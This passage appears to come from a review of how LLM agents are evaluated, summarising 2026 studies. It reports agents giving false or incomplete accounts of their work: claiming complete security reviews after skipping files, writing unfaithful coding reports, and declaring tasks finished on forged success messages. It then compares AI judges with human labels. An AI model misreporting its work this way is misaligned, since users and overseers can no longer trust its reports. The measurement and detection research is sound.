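*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models jobs such as a security audit, in which they had to review a set of files and say how they had scoped it. The files were short enough for every model to read in full. A program then searched the log of each run for at least one distinctive line from every file, which is a lenient test of reading.

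The agent left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs it claimed a complete review, and in 27.5% it didn't mention the gap, so about four in five incomplete reviews misled the user. When Claude Opus 5 skipped files, it claimed a complete review 59.0% of the time and otherwise admitted the gap. Grok 4.6 made the false claim in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs but didn't mention the gap in another 65.9%. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. Checking the final files would not reveal which ones the agent skipped, since reading a file doesn't change it.

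The problem is also common in everyday work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 real reports with records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In one session, an agent said its change ensured that some database tables would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's routine discarded every command it was supposed to run. When users challenged such claims, fixing the problem took an average of 4.3 more user messages.

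Some false reports are not careless. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success message and declared the job done without checking the order. Four of the paper's six text-based agents declared nearly every altered task finished, but 54% to 85% of those runs had failed.

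Agents can also reach a goal without reporting it. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested agents that move around a simulated space and must report when they reach a goal. One model, InternVL3.5-38B, reached the goal 399 times but failed to report it in 201 of those cases, mostly because it kept moving.

An agent may make fewer false claims of success when someone else can check the result. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 1,730 failed customer-service runs on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The agent claimed success in 45% of airline failures and 47% of retail failures, but in only 3% of telecom failures, where the simulated customer could also inspect the state of things. Telecom tasks differ in other ways, so the customer's access may not fully explain the lower rate.

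### AI models as judges

A company that runs an agent for real customers has no reference copy of the right answer, so it often asks another AI model to read the conversation and pass or fail it. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested this on 2,160 τ²-bench runs. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of runs but agreed with the benchmark's own check on only 56.2%. It was consistent and often wrong, as became clear when two people labelled 120 of the runs. The table shows how the methods compared with their labels on whether the agent had handled the request correctly, adjusted to represent all the runs:

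| Judge | Agreed with people | Passed bad work | Failed good work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's check | 81.8% | 7.0% | 11.2% |
| AI judge | 58.4% | 39.9% | 1.8% |
| AI judge with the company's policy | 62.2% | 37.8% | 0.0% |
| Rule: did a change happen if and only if one should have? | 76.6% | 21.6% | 1.9% |

In 11 of the labelled runs, the agent had made a change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking that couldn't be cancelled. The AI judge passed all 11, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, passed six. When GPT-5.6 Sol also had the policy, it rejected all 11, but it also rejected 40 of the 55 runs that the people considered correct in every respect.

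AI judges did much better in other tests. In *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests phone agents on personalised tasks, an AI judge and a person agreed on 95.7% of the criteria and 97.0% of the overall verdicts across 100 runs. The most likely reason is that the judge had specific written criteria to apply. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* supports this explanation. Its AI judges matched people well on narrow questions, such as whether an agent had read a file, but struggled to judge whether it had followed its instructions over a long log.

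Criteria alone may not be enough. Advani gave the full task specification to judge models from 2024 and 2025, and they still separated real from false success poorly, scoring at most 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They gave higher marks to runs that ended in confident language, regardless of what had happened. Yang and colleagues had more success with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which they told to compare each claim in a report with the records. It scored 93.06% at telling faithful from unfaithful reports, about 13 points higher than when it was simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

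People are also an imperfect standard. *AgentLens* (2026) describes grading long coding runs by hand as exhausting and error-prone. It also reports that, in small informal trials, an AI judge agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other.

### The same task for different users

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCUABench*, measured completion and satisfaction separately on the same runs. Simulated users requested 74 web tasks, of which 38 asked for information and 36 required an action such as sending an offer. The users had 44 profiles, each with 37 attributes such as age, income, patience and skill with technology. The profiles fell into four groups: experts, older adults, young adults and practical people with a deadline.

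GPT-5.6-terra played each user. It received the profile and the original instruction, and wrote a request in that person's own words. The agent saw only this request and could ask up to five questions. Nine models attempted every task for four users and once with the original wording, making 3,330 runs. Li and colleagues then recorded three things:

- **Completion** is the share of the original task's requirements that the agent met. An AI judge with a list of requirements scored the information tasks, and a program that inspected the site scored the actions.
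- **Intent** is whether the user raised each requirement in the conversation and whether the agent acted on it, correctly or not.
- **Satisfaction** is the simulated user's own rating from 1 to 5, with a statement of whether they thought the task was done. For actions, the user rated the work again after seeing what had changed on the site.

| Who asked | Completion | Satisfaction on delivery |
|---|---|---|
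| Original wording | 0.689 | 4.04 |
| Expert | 0.504 | 3.59 |
| Practical | 0.445 | 3.33 |
| Young | 0.414 | 3.42 |
| Older | 0.402 | 3.10 |

The two measures broadly agree across user groups, except that young users were more satisfied than practical ones even though the agents completed less of their tasks. The measures agree less on individual runs. When the agent met every requirement, simulated users with profiles gave a 5 in 62.7% of runs and a 3 or lower in 25.9%. With the original wording, the figures were 84.1% and 9.5%.

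Users also often accepted failed work, judging the job done in 56% of 800 failed actions, and in 27% after seeing the site. Some of the failures were what the user had asked for. In 138 of the 343 actions that failed only when a profiled user made the request, the agent had rightly stopped because the user wanted a draft or a review first, or meant to finish the job personally. Among the other 205, the agent's false reports seem to have made users more accepting, since they rated the work 3.47 when the final message misreported the outcome and 3.13 when it was accurate.

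The intent labels help to explain the lost points. In 59.9% of the 1,230 runs that scored lower than runs with the original wording, the agent acted on what the user raised but still got something wrong. In 17.1%, it missed only things the user never mentioned. Making GPT-6 Astra ask a question before acting didn't help; its completion for these users fell from 0.434 to 0.421.

Checking the site a second time doesn't settle whether the user got what they asked for. After this check, the average rating for the 138 cases where the agent was right to stop fell from 3.69 to 1.86, because the simulated user still had the original instruction, which said to submit. One older user wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent an offer. Two models stopped at the draft, but that user rated one 5 and the other 2.

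Li and colleagues also had two people judge 990 of the runs. The two people agreed with the AI judge on whether a requirement was met 86.2% and 88.2% of the time. They agreed with it on whether the user had raised a requirement 88.1% and 84.7% of the time, but this means less, because the AI judge marked 82.6% of requirements as raised, and a person who always answered "raised" would have matched it that often.

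The two people exactly matched the simulated user's satisfaction rating in only 37.5% and 37.3% of runs, though they came within a point in nearly 80%. They agreed more often with an AI judge that rated the work from outside the conversation (48.6% and 58.2%). Neither person was the user, so this doesn't show which rating a real user would have given. The results suggest that it is easier to judge whether a requirement was met than how pleased somebody else would be.

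### The judge each view would trust

| View | Most suitable judge | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| State | automatic checker | damage outside the state it checks |
| Act | checker or AI judge that reads the log of actions | which action a vague request stood for |
| Obedience | tester who changes the instruction and runs the agent again | the agent's reasons, from a single run |
| Intent | user who has inspected the work | faults the user didn't look for |
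| Delegation | person or AI judge with the messages, rules and log | what the user had in mind but gave no sign of |

In version 3 of the shop owner's story, a checker that counts duplicates passes the restored backup, and the owner may be satisfied until a customer asks about a missing order. In version 4, the agent can truthfully report that it deleted one record from each pair, and an AI judge that sees only the owner's instruction has no basis for rejecting the result. The owner would object only after noticing the old addresses.

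Version 5 would probably get past all four judges. Asking the agent why it made the deletions would not help much, since it might say it was following instructions. Only changing the instruction would expose Version 5, and ordinary users are unlikely to run that test.

On the intent view, the owner is in the best position to know what they meant. But in version 6, the owner might complain before reading why the agent deleted nothing.

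Under the delegation view, someone has to judge whether the agent acted reasonably, and people disagree about that. Im's two annotators worked from the same written policy and agreed in 65.0% of runs on whether the agent had complied. After they met to settle their criteria, they agreed in 74.2%.
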